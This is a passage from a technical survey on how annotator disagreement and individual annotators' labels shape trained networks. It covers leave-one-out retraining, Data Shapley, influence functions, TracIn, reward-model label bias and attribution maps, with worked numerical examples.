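Two studies reach different conclusions about whether language models side with particular demographic groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that they do. The researchers had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash judge texts from four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, using three versions of the instructions. They compared about 75,000 of the models' labels with those of individual annotators and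 estimated how the chance of a match varied with the annotator's gender, race and education.

The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group over another lay between 0.46 and 0.55, and the favoured group changed from one dataset to the next. The models agreed slightly more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but slightly more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among a text's annotators predicted the models' agreement far better than demographics did. This is partly because no single label can match most annotators when they are evenly split.

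Brown and colleagues divided each characteristic into only two categories, such as white and non-white, which could hide differences within a category. In the jury-learning experiment, for example, the standard classifier predicted Asian annotators' ratings better than Black annotators', and combining the two groups into a single non-white category would hide that difference.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, report a consistent demographic pattern in four small language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They did not compare labels directly:

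1. Score how poorly each annotator's label fits the probabilities that a model gives to the possible labels.
2. Summarise each annotator by the three quartiles of their scores, the values that divide the sorted scores into four equal parts.
3. Summarise the model in the same way, using only texts where it chose a label that no annotator had given.
4. Find the quarter of annotators whose three numbers are most similar to the model's, and count how many come from each demographic group.

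If similarity were unrelated to demographics, about 25% of each group would fall in the nearest quarter. Only one of the four datasets had suitable demographic information, so all the annotators in this comparison come from it. When Lai and colleagues summarised the models using the other three datasets, this share was always lowest for men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa (21% to 22%) and always highest for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania (28% to 29%). They suggest that the models share a bias from their pretraining text.

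The evidence for such a bias is weak. The Sub-Saharan African group had 169 annotators, and the share of a group that size would typically vary by about three percentage points by chance. The results were also nearly identical for all twelve combinations of model and dataset, which suggests they depend more on the annotators' scores than on anything particular to the models. When the models' summaries came from the same dataset as the annotators, the group's figure ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the model. The three quartiles also don't record which texts produced the scores, so two people who disagree about every text could have the same quartiles.

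The studies do not contradict each other directly, because Brown and colleagues did not compare world regions and Lai and colleagues did not report how often the models matched each group's labels. The dataset that Lai and colleagues used for the demographic comparison has about 32 annotators per text. Comparing a model's label for each text with each annotator's label would test the regional pattern without relying on the quartiles.

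## Measuring how much each annotator's labels changed the network

Agreement curves can't show whose labels shaped a network, because the network could match Dana, who never labelled a training post, as often as it matches Ann, who did. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the network without one annotator's labels and compare the results. Other methods need less computation because they estimate the difference from the gradients of the loss instead of retraining.

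### Retraining without one annotator

The developer trains the network several times with everyone's labels and several times without one annotator's, then compares the average predictions on held-out posts.

With majority votes, an annotator's label matters when the other two disagree. Removing Ann leaves 170 of the 1,000 posts tied, removing Ben leaves 150, and removing Cho leaves 80. The effect on the network depends on the rule for ties. A coin toss changes about half of the tied labels. If the developer treats every tie as "not hateful", removing Ann changes none of the labels on the 120 sarcastic posts. If the developer drops tied posts, no sarcastic posts remain in the training data. Soft labels need no such rule, because a one-to-one split gives a target of 1/2.

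A single run on each side may not be enough to detect a small effect. Suppose the average prediction for sarcastic posts varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.07. Averaging ten runs on each side reduces this to 0.02.

Deleting a column also reduces the amount of data, so someone who labelled a lot may look influential for that reason alone. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that leaving out whole datasets similarly overestimates the influence of large ones. A useful control is to delete one randomly chosen label from every post. On a sarcastic post, this removes Cho's label a third of the time, leaving a target of 0, and Ann's or Ben's otherwise, leaving 1/2. The average target is still 1/3. Any further change when the developer deletes Cho's labels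 instead must come from how Cho labelled the posts, not from the number of labels.

*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) describes an experiment of this kind on TexBiG, a dataset for training networks to find objects on document pages and draw boxes around them. The researchers divided the annotators into four groups of one to three people and left out each group in turn. Average precision, the score in the table, measures how well a network finds the objects and places the boxes.

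| Group left out | Share of annotations removed | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26.8% | 47.1 |
| B | 38.4% | 49.8 |
| C | 18.2% | 48.1 |
| D | 16.7% | 48.3 |

The network did best without group B, the largest group, even though that left only 61.6% of the annotations. The study concludes that annotators' precision matters more than their number. But group B may have drawn boxes by a different standard from the one behind the test labels. Leaving out a group also removed 20% to 30% of the images, so the scores don't separate the effect of the annotators from the effect of their images.

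Before retraining a network, a developer can count how many training targets would change if some annotators were removed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this for human feedback on language models in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. When they filtered out the least consistent annotators, the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The network's outputs might change less than that after retraining if it had never learned the old labels well, or more because each changed label also affects its outputs on similar prompts.

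Retraining is practical when there are few annotators. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues needed 20.5 minutes per run for majority-vote training. At that speed, ten runs with all 18 annotators and ten more for each annotator left out would take about 65 hours. For the jury-learning dataset, just one run for each of the 17,280 people left out would take about eight months.

### Data Shapley

Leaving out one person at a time understates the influence of annotators who label alike, as with Ann and Amy. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, address this with Data Shapley, which measures what each source of data adds to every possible combination of the others. It comes from a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint project. With annotators as the sources, the value of annotator a is

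φ_a = (1/n) Σ [V(S + a) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here n is the number of annotators and V(S) is the test score of a network trained only on the labels of group S. The sum runs over every group S that excludes a, including the empty one, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size as S. The formula gives the average gain in score when a joins, if annotators join one by one in random order.

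Ghorbani and Zou prove that this is the only formula, up to a constant factor, that meets three conditions. A source that never changes the score has a value of zero. Two sources that always add the same amount to the score have equal values, as Ann and Amy would. A source's value for two test items together is the sum of its values for each.

Suppose a developer trains networks on majority votes, breaking ties by coin toss, and scores them against the majority label on the 200 contested posts. A network with no labels guesses and scores 50%. A network trained on Cho's labels alone scores 40%, so adding Cho's labels first lowers the score by 10 points. Adding them after Ann's lowers it from 85% to 62.5%, and adding them after Ben's lowers it from 75% to 57.5%. Adding them last breaks the 80 ties between Ann and Ben and raises the score from 80% to 100%. Cho's average effect over the six possible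 orders is −3.3 points. The next table also gives the values when Cho's own labels are the test labels.

| Test labels | Ann | Ben | Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 30.4 | 22.9 | −3.3 |
| Cho's labels | −19.6 | −27.1 | 36.7 |

Both rows use the same training labels and networks, so Data Shapley with a test score measures how useful someone's labels are for meeting a chosen standard, not their influence as such. Cho's value of −3.3 is a weighted average of effects that range from −22.5 to +20 points. To measure influence, a developer can replace the test score with a prediction. If V is the probability of "hateful" that a network trained on soft labels gives a sarcastic post, and V is 0.5 without any labels, Cho's value is +0.44 and Ann's and Ben's are −0.31 each.

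The number of possible groups doubles with every annotator. Three annotators form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and eighteen form 262,144. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders of the data sources, add one source at a time, retrain after each addition and average each source's gains. They stop an order early once the score is close to that of the full dataset. Even so, 100 orders of 18 annotators take up to 1,800 training runs.

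They also applied the method to groups of people, treating 22 British health centres as the sources for a classifier that predicted disease. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but in Nottingham the patients who developed the disease were not significantly older than the others, so the negative value does not necessarily mean that the centre's records were wrong. Similarly, an annotator can have a negative value because their labels follow a different pattern from the test set's.

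### Influence functions

Influence functions use a single trained network to estimate how removing labels from its training data would change it. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to find data points that distort a model, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews the method, which starts by estimating the effect of giving some labels very slightly more weight.

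Let R(θ) be the total loss over all labels, where θ stands for the network's weights. Suppose the developer multiplies the weight of Cho's labels by 1 + ε. Training then minimises

R(θ) + ε Σ L_i(θ)

where the sum runs over Cho's labels. Write ∇ for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every weight in the network. At a minimum the gradient is zero. Before the change, this means ∇R(θ) = 0. Afterwards the weights have moved by some small amount Δ, and

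∇R(θ + Δ) + ε Σ ∇L_i(θ + Δ) = 0

For a small Δ, the first term is approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table that records how much each slope changes when each weight moves. Dropping terms that multiply ε by Δ and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ Σ ∇L_i(θ)

Removing Cho's labels means setting ε to −1. The resulting change in any output f, such as a predicted probability, is approximately

f(without Cho) − f ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹ Σ ∇L_i(θ)

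The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the products. An annotator's estimated influence is therefore the sum of the estimates for their individual labels.

The sarcastic posts allow a check by hand. Suppose a single adjustable score, z, determines the prediction p for all of them, and the network has learned p = 1/3. For each label y, the slope of the loss with respect to z is p − y. Cho's 120 labels contribute 120 × (1/3 − 1) = −80, and Ann's contribute 120 × 1/3 = 40. Each of the 360 labels adds p(1 − p) = 2/9 to the Hessian, for a total of 80. The slope of p with respect to z is also 2/9, so removing Cho's labels should change p by 2/9 × (−80)/80, or about −0.22.

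| Labels removed | Estimated change in p | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's | +0.11 | +0.17 |
| Ben's | +0.11 | +0.17 |
| Cho's | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| Ann's and Ben's | +0.22 | +0.67 |

The estimates rank the three people correctly but are a third too small, because removing one of three annotators is not a slight change. In this example, if N people label every post, the estimate for one of them is (N − 1)/N of the true change, or 90% with ten annotators. The error is larger for groups, and the estimate for Ann and Ben together is a third of the true change.

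Influence functions also require each annotator's labels to enter the loss separately or through a soft label. If a network is trained on majority votes, giving Ann's vote slightly more weight does not reverse any two-to-one majority, so the estimated influence of every annotator is zero. Yet removing Ann's votes entirely would leave 170 ties. A developer can instead recompute the majority votes without Ann and estimate the effect of the changed targets.

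A network with 110 million weights, about the size of BERT, has a Hessian with roughly 12 quadrillion entries, which is far too large to store or invert. Researchers approximate its effect from gradients. They also add a small constant to its diagonal, a step called damping, because the Hessian of a neural network usually has no inverse. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers often stop earlier.

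### Gradient tracing

TracIn, short for "tracing gradient descent influence", follows the training process itself. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up how much the loss on a test item changes each time the network trains on a given example. One step of gradient descent on label i moves the weights by −η ∇L_i, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on the test item falls by

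η ∇L_i · ∇L_test

A positive result means that the step made the test label more probable, and a negative one that it made the label less probable, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Recording every step would be expensive, so the practical version uses saved checkpoints:

TracIn(i, test) = Σ η_t ∇L_i(θ_t) · ∇L_test(θ_t)

The sum runs over the checkpoints t. Using only a few of them can make the estimate less accurate. *Unlearning Traces* adds these scores over a whole dataset, and adding them over one annotator's labels gives that annotator's score.

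The score for an annotator's training labels depends on whose label the developer attaches to the test post. On a held-out sarcastic post, Cho's training labels get a positive score if the test label is Cho's and a negative one if it is Ann's. The developer can avoid this choice by tracing z, the network's score for "hateful". A training label y pushes z in proportion to y − p, where p is the network's predicted probability of "hateful", about 1/2 before training.

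| Predicted probability | Push from Cho | Push from Ann | Push from Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, before training | +1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1/3, after training | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

At first, Ann's and Ben's labels together outweigh Cho's, so the prediction falls. As it falls, each of Cho's labels pushes it up harder, and each of the others pushes it down less. At 1/3, each of Cho's labels pushes twice as hard as each of Ann's or Ben's, so the pushes cancel and the prediction stops changing.

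TracIn keeps adding these pushes after they have begun to cancel. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and training continues for another 100 passes over one sarcastic post. Cho's total grows by 6.7, Ann's and Ben's each fall by 3.3, and the network barely changes. The scores therefore measure how hard each person's labels pushed the network during training, which can differ from how much the trained network would change without those labels. Scores from training runs of different lengths are not comparable.

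Careless mistakes also produce large gradients, because the pushes are largest where the network assigns a label low probability. *Unlearning Traces* notes that such outliers can lead TracIn to overestimate an example's influence. Cho's dissents all push predictions on sarcastic posts the same way, whereas wrong clicks on random posts would push predictions on different kinds of posts in different directions. The total push on each kind of post is therefore more informative than the sum of the sizes of all the pushes.

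Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the exact version of TracIn assumes training on one example at a time with plain gradient descent. Real training uses mini-batches and usually a more complex update rule.

### Finding decisions that rest on one expert

Most methods for handling disagreement need several labels per item, but workplaces often record only one person's decision on each case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) used influence functions to estimate whether other experts would have decided the same way.

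The main example is the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. A network trained on past decisions might predict with 97% confidence that a worker would dismiss a certain kind of call. Perhaps every worker dismisses such calls, or perhaps one worker on the night shift handled nearly all of them. The network's confidence alone doesn't show which is true.

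For each case, De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate how the predicted probability would change if one expert's decisions counted slightly more. They use the formula derived above and divide by the number of cases the expert handled. The result is an influence per decision, so it does not show the total effect of someone who handled thousands of cases. They then summarise the influences of all experts on a case with three measures:

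- **Centre of mass.** Sort the experts from most to least influential, ignoring signs, and average their ranks, weighted by influence. For four experts with influences of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the result is 15/8, or about 1.9. It would be 2.5 if all four had equal influence and 1 if a single expert had all of it.
- **Aligned influence.** Compute the share of total influence that pushes towards the network's prediction.
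- **Largest influence.** If even this is close to zero, no expert's weight matters much to the prediction.

In the hotline experiment, a decision counted as consistent if the network had predicted it with at least about 95% probability and its influences met one of two conditions: the centre of mass exceeded 4 and the aligned influence exceeded 0.8, or the largest influence was below 0.002.

The second measure has a weakness that follows from the derivation. At an exact minimum, the gradients of all the decisions sum to zero, so the experts' pushes cancel, as Ann's, Ben's and Cho's do. If every expert had handled the same number of cases, aligned influence would be 0.5 for every case with any influence, even when the experts agreed. It can exceed 0.8 only because experts handle different numbers of cases, or because training stops early or includes a penalty on the weights. The third measure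 avoids this problem because a network that is almost certain of a decision barely reacts to small changes in weight.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then built a second classifier. It learned the expert's decision for consistent cases and a recorded outcome for all others. They first tested this on emergency-room data with 20 simulated experts who decided which patients needed priority. The recorded outcome was admission to hospital, but older patients and those in severe pain also needed priority. The table gives the chance that a classifier ranks a patient who needs priority above one who does not.

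| Simulated experts | Outcomes only | Experts' decisions only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of them turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| One sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
| All of them turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The influence measures are meant to detect the situation in the second row, and the estimates showed that one expert disagreed with the others. When the researchers lowered the threshold for aligned influence to 0.1, the combined classifier learned that expert's bias and its score dropped to 0.596. With thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8, the score stayed at about 0.80. In the third row, all the experts share the bias, so no measure of disagreement can reveal it.

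The hotline data covered 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, with more than 800 variables. The recorded outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. A classifier trained only on this outcome gave too little priority to cases where investigators confirmed the allegation or offered services to the family. The combined classifier ranked those cases considerably better and predicted removals about as well. Among the quarter of calls it ranked highest, 50.0% involved a Black child, compared with 48.8% for the classifier trained on outcomes and 51.9% for the one trained on workers' decisions.

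These results support the influence estimates only indirectly. De-Arteaga and colleagues checked whether the estimates led to a better classifier, but did not retrain it without individual experts' labels to see whether the predictions changed as estimated.

### Biased labels in reward models

Developers who train language models on annotators' choices between two answers often begin with a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. The reward model, usually a language model with a new output layer, learns to score the chosen answer higher by minimising

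L = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r is the score. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, so a habit that the reward model picks up from its annotators can spread to every answer.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for two such habits, favouring long answers and favouring sycophantic ones. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and reversed 6.56% of the choices to favour longer answers in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers in another. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3 on each altered set.

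To find the reversed labels, they estimated how each training label affected the loss on a small validation set of good examples, and treated labels that raised this loss as suspect. The validation set for length had 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also concise, and the one for sycophancy had 171 in which the better answer was objective. Their approximation replaced the Hessian with products of gradients, and they compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

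With influence functions, a reversed label scored as more suspect than an unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy. The figure was about 60% for other methods that gave each label a score. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions found 5.3% more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o did for length and 14.8% more for sycophancy.

Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original data. People who reviewed the 100 most suspect labels judged 47 wrong and 38 correct, and the other 15 comparisons were ties. In a random sample of 100 labels, they judged 13 wrong. The method can therefore find real errors as well as planted ones.

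The study identified individual biased labels, but a developer who knows who gave each label could add up the scores for each annotator. The total would depend heavily on the validation set. If the preferred answer in every validation example is the concise one, an annotator who sincerely prefers detailed answers will look harmful. Using validation examples from another dataset reduced the detection rate for length-biased labels from 80% to 62%, so the validation set also needs to resemble the training data.

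In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a non-expert who gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The non-expert labelled 8,218 pairs of answers and the expert 432. They used the expert's pairs as the validation set, found which of the non-expert's labels helped or harmed the reward model, and adjusted the non-expert's weights accordingly. Agreement between the two sets of labels rose by 15.8 percentage points. Both sets of labels came from formulas applied to the same quality scores, but real annotators may also disagree about how correct or coherent an answer is.

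Researchers can also use influence estimates to overwrite disputed labels. In *INFFEED*, Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) replaced the labels of some items with the most common label among the training items that influenced them most. On HateXplain, a weighted version of this vote raised a BERT network's F1 from 0.622 to 0.653. For sarcastic posts, the most influential items would probably be other sarcastic posts. If those carried the majority's label, the procedure would replace Cho's labels with Ann and Ben's.

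### How accurate the estimates are

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates for image classifiers were fairly accurate in small networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers. Accuracy also varied with the test item and with how strongly training penalised large weights. The cause is disputed. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the earlier experiments and the procedures used to validate the estimates. Zhu and Cangelosi name random starting weights as one source of the mismatch between the estimates and the results of retraining, so some apparent errors may come from the comparison itself.

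**Single labels.** *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that, like TracIn, follow the training process. The study skipped one example at one training step, repeated the remaining steps exactly, and measured the change in loss. Everything else stayed the same, so random starting weights couldn't affect the comparison. The networks were trained with AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adjusts each weight's step size based on past gradients. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects, which is 1 if both put the examples in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

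| Network | Learning rate | Estimate assumes plain gradient descent | Estimate accounts for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

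Accounting for AdamW helped in every case, but estimates were still poor at high learning rates. Errors also grew with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. TracIn also assumes plain gradient descent and does not model how later steps alter the effect of earlier ones, so it may do no better than the third column.

A developer can estimate the effect of removing all of one annotator's labels by adding up the estimates for each label. Errors in these estimates may partly cancel, but removing thousands of labels is a larger change than the formula assumes. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that the estimated and actual effects of removing groups correlated well on several real datasets, even where the estimates were far off in size. They also show that this correlation is not guaranteed. The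 estimates for Ann, Ben and Cho put the three annotators in the right order but get the size of their effects wrong. Such estimates are therefore better suited to choosing which annotators to investigate than to reporting how much each one changed the network.

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) raise a different doubt, that similar gradients may reflect the format of an answer more than its subject. They rewrote questions from five benchmarks, including trivia, mathematics and programming, in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured text. This produced 35 datasets in which subject and format varied independently. They then measured the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

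After a correction for noise, the similarity was about 0.4 between different subjects in the same type of format and about 0 between the same questions in different types of format. This pattern held for eight language models with 1 to 13 billion weights. Kim and colleagues also examined LESS, a method that uses gradients to select training data for a particular task. For a multiple-choice test, LESS picked examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool.

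In a dataset where everyone answers "hateful" or "not hateful", differences in answer format can't explain differences between annotators. If some annotators chose a label and others wrote a comment, an annotator who wrote long comments might seem to influence a language model's long answers, whatever the comments said. The researchers tested only English question-answering tasks and acknowledge that training examples in the right format often improve a model's results.

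Other evidence suggests that influence estimates can detect more than surface similarity. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites work in which influence functions linked logic problems that a large model solved with the same kind of step-by-step reasoning and, in another case, separated examples that used different circuits in a network trained on two arithmetic tasks. Kim and colleagues measured gradient similarity without the Hessian, so their result applies more directly to TracIn than to influence functions.

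### Checking the estimates by retraining

A developer with too many annotators to retrain without each one can still test the estimates on a few. Several comparisons address the doubts above:

1. Pick about ten annotators with high, middling and low estimates. Retrain several times without each, and check whether the actual changes come in the same order as the estimates. This tests the approximation in the developer's own network.
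2. Remove some annotators in pairs, especially pairs who label alike, and compare the actual change with the sum of the two estimates. A large gap means that individual scores do not add up to the influence of a group.
3. Delete Cho's labels from the sarcastic posts in one run, and from an equal number of uncontested posts of similar length and style in another. If every post has a soft label, the second deletion changes no targets, so it should leave the predictions for sarcastic posts almost unchanged. If the estimates are nevertheless similar for both deletions, they are responding to the form of the posts.
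4. Add a simulated annotator who follows a known rule, such as calling every post with a question mark hateful. The estimates should show that this annotator raises the predictions for posts with question marks, and retraining should confirm the size of the effect.

Each comparison needs the original training procedure. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider the case where someone has only the finished network and its training data, as when they download a published model. They propose training the network further, once on all the data and once without the examples in question, and averaging the difference between the two runs over several random orders. The run on all the data is necessary because the network may not have finished learning, so further training could change its predictions even if nobody's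 labels were removed.

Further training without Cho's labels would show how much the finished network still depends on them, but not how much they contributed originally, because the network starts with everything it has already learned from Cho. Wei, Padhi and colleagues compared how well eight gradient-based methods predict the result of such further training on tables, images and text. Methods that use only gradients sometimes predicted it well at first but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never matched the simpler methods' best results.

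## Explanation techniques that show whose labelling a network has adopted

Retraining without Cho's labels shows how much they changed the network's predictions, but not which parts of a post the network responds to. Developers use explanation techniques to try to identify those parts. If the network relies on the words that Cho marked as evidence, a developer may conclude that it also labels posts as Cho does.

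An explanation can describe an annotator's own reasoning, a model's imitation of that annotator, or the shared network that makes the final decision. Published examples often don't distinguish between these. For an annotator named Cho, a map labelled "Cho's focus" usually describes the model's imitation of Cho, since nobody recorded where Cho looked.

### How to make an attribution map

The most direct way to make an attribution map is to delete the words of a post one at a time and record how the prediction changes. If a network gives a post a 0.90 probability of being hateful, but 0.40 without a certain word, that word scores 0.50.

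Many methods use slopes instead, which takes less computation. They calculate how fast the network's score for "hateful" changes with each of the numbers that represent a word, and multiply each slope by its number. In logistic regression, this makes each input's contribution its weight times its value.

Networks such as BERT also produce maps as a by-product. Each layer updates a word's vector with a weighted average of information from the whole text, and the weights are called attention. The classifier takes as input the vector of a marker at the start of the text, so the attention weights from that marker to each word can serve as a map. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method and a variant that averages the weights from every position.

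A map is plausible if it matches the words people marked, and faithful if it reflects what the network used. Two common measures of faithfulness are

comprehensiveness = p(whole post) − p(post without the top words)

sufficiency = p(whole post) − p(top words alone)

where p is the probability of the predicted class. If p is 0.90 for the whole post, 0.30 without the top words and 0.85 for those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful map has a high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency.

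A map can become more plausible without improving on both measures of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to mark the parts of a post behind their decision. They found that even networks that classified posts very well did not score high on plausibility or faithfulness. Muscato and colleagues compared several methods that train a network's attention on these marks. The token-F1 between map and marks was 0.41 for the dataset's original method and 0.65 for a later one, but comprehensiveness was 0.42 for both. Sufficiency improved from 0.16 to −0.01. They ran each method with only one fixed random seed, so small differences could be due to chance.

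### Comparing a map with one annotator's marks

Researchers usually merge the annotators' marks before comparing them with a map. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a word if at least half of the annotators who marked anything chose it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares keeping every word that anyone marked with keeping only the words that everyone marked, and suggests that the disputed words help a network detect hate speech. Merged marks no longer show who chose each word. This matters because annotators disagree about which words to mark almost as much as they disagree about labels. Muscato and colleagues report agreement among HateXplain's annotators of 0.49 for marks and 0.42 for labels, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance.

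Comparing the network's map with each annotator's marks separately has its own difficulty, because some people mark more words than others. Suppose Ann marks only the insult in a post, while Cho marks the insult and the three words that name its target. The network's map scores the insult highest and those three words next. The token-F1 for each annotator depends on how many words the developer takes from the map.

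| Words taken from the map | Token-F1 with Ann | Token-F1 with Cho |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The same map can therefore favour either annotator. The area under the precision-recall curve needs no cut-off because it measures whether marked words rank above unmarked ones. It is 1 for both Ann and Cho here, so it does not distinguish between them.

Some annotators mark no words, so there is nothing to compare with a network's map. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) notes that posts in HateXplain's "normal" class have no marked words. If Ann, Ben and Cho likewise marked words only in posts they labelled hateful, only Cho would mark any in the sarcastic posts. A network's map could then match Cho's marks perfectly even if the network detected the sarcasm and labelled every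 such post "not hateful".

### One map trained on several people's marks

Zhang, Gu and colleagues, in *MAGI*, trained networks to classify medical scans and to base their decisions on the regions that annotators had marked. Each image has a single class label, such as whether it contains a lung nodule, so the annotators differ only in the regions they mark. The map comes from Grad-CAM, which takes the visual patterns that a late layer detects, weights each by its effect on the class score, and adds them up. The part of the loss that concerns the map is

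L = Σ_i Σ_a w_a |E_ia − map_i|

E_ia is the region that a second network generates for annotator a on image i. That network learns to imitate each annotator's marks and also supplies regions for annotators who did not mark the image. The bars mean the sum of the differences over all pixels, and the weights w_a are learned and add up to 1.

The researchers trained on only 100 lung images and 40 pancreas images, and randomly shifted the edges of the marked regions to imitate careless annotation. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

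| Training | Lung | Pancreas |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Class labels and merged regions | 67.4% | 88.8% |
| MAGI | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| Best other method that uses marked regions | 68.6% | 89.9% |

The loss formula indicates that MAGI settles disagreements between annotators by favouring the weighted median at each pixel, since that value minimises a weighted sum of absolute differences. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the map with the lowest loss follows the region generated for the first annotator at every pixel, even where the other two regions agree with each other. Training can also lower the loss by moving weight to the annotator whose generated region most resembles the map. A high weight may therefore reflect that resemblance rather than careful marking.

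MAGI's map explains the shared network, but training pushes the map towards imitations of the annotators' regions. A later match between the map and one annotator's regions is therefore weak evidence that the network has adopted that person's judgement.

### Separate filters for each annotator

Cheng, Shiau and colleagues (2023), in *TAX*, worked on segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Annotators may agree that a picture contains a horse but draw its outline more or less tightly. TAX gives each annotator their own set of filters in the network's last layers, plus one set that all of them share. For a new image, it works as follows:

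1. Compare each region with prototypes, which are learned vectors that represent typical regions from each annotator's training images.
2. Choose the annotator whose prototype is most similar, or the shared set if a shared prototype is.
3. Use the chosen filters to classify the pixels in that region.

The method can then show which annotator's filters drew a given part of the outline, and display the training patch that led to the choice of those filters. The first part of this explanation is faithful by design, because those filters did compute the result and each annotator's filters learned only from that person's labels, although the earlier layers learned from everyone's.

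Most of the tests used simulated annotators. The researchers divided PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, into four parts. They widened the outlines in the first part, tightened them in the second, straightened them in the third and left the fourth alone. They did the same with colonoscopy images. On the photographs, each set of filters matched its own annotator's style better than an ordinary network did, by 1.9 to 5.1 points of overlap. With real radiologists' outlines of lung nodules, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.8.

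TAX also identified the correct simulated annotator for 85.8% of the PASCAL VOC test images, compared with about 25% expected from guessing among the four. Widening an outline does not alter the photograph, so if the photographs had been divided randomly, nothing in a new one would reveal its annotator. The four annotators were therefore probably assigned different kinds of photographs, and TAX learned who had handled which kind. If so, its attributions of style partly reflect how the work was divided.

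Networks pick up clues to an annotator's identity where they exist. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three language datasets whose annotators had written the examples. Adding the writer's ID to the input raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on science questions and from 82.9% to 84.5% on inference. A gain of 1.7 points on common-sense questions was not statistically significant. BERT could also identify prolific writers from the text alone, with an F1 of 0.80 for a person who had written 24% of the science questions.

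Testing on a random split made the networks look better than they were. Accuracy on the science questions was 12 to 23 points lower when the test questions came from small groups of writers who were absent from the training data. To check whether some writers' questions were harder, Geva and colleagues moved up to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, so the network had needed examples of that writer's language.

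The way a project assigns posts can make it possible to tell from a post's text who labelled it, even though annotators who only label a post leave none of their own writing style in it. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's data, the dialect of a comment reveals which three people labelled it. An attribution map might then highlight dialect words that have nothing to do with sexism, because they indicate whose standard applies.

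### Separate attention for each annotator

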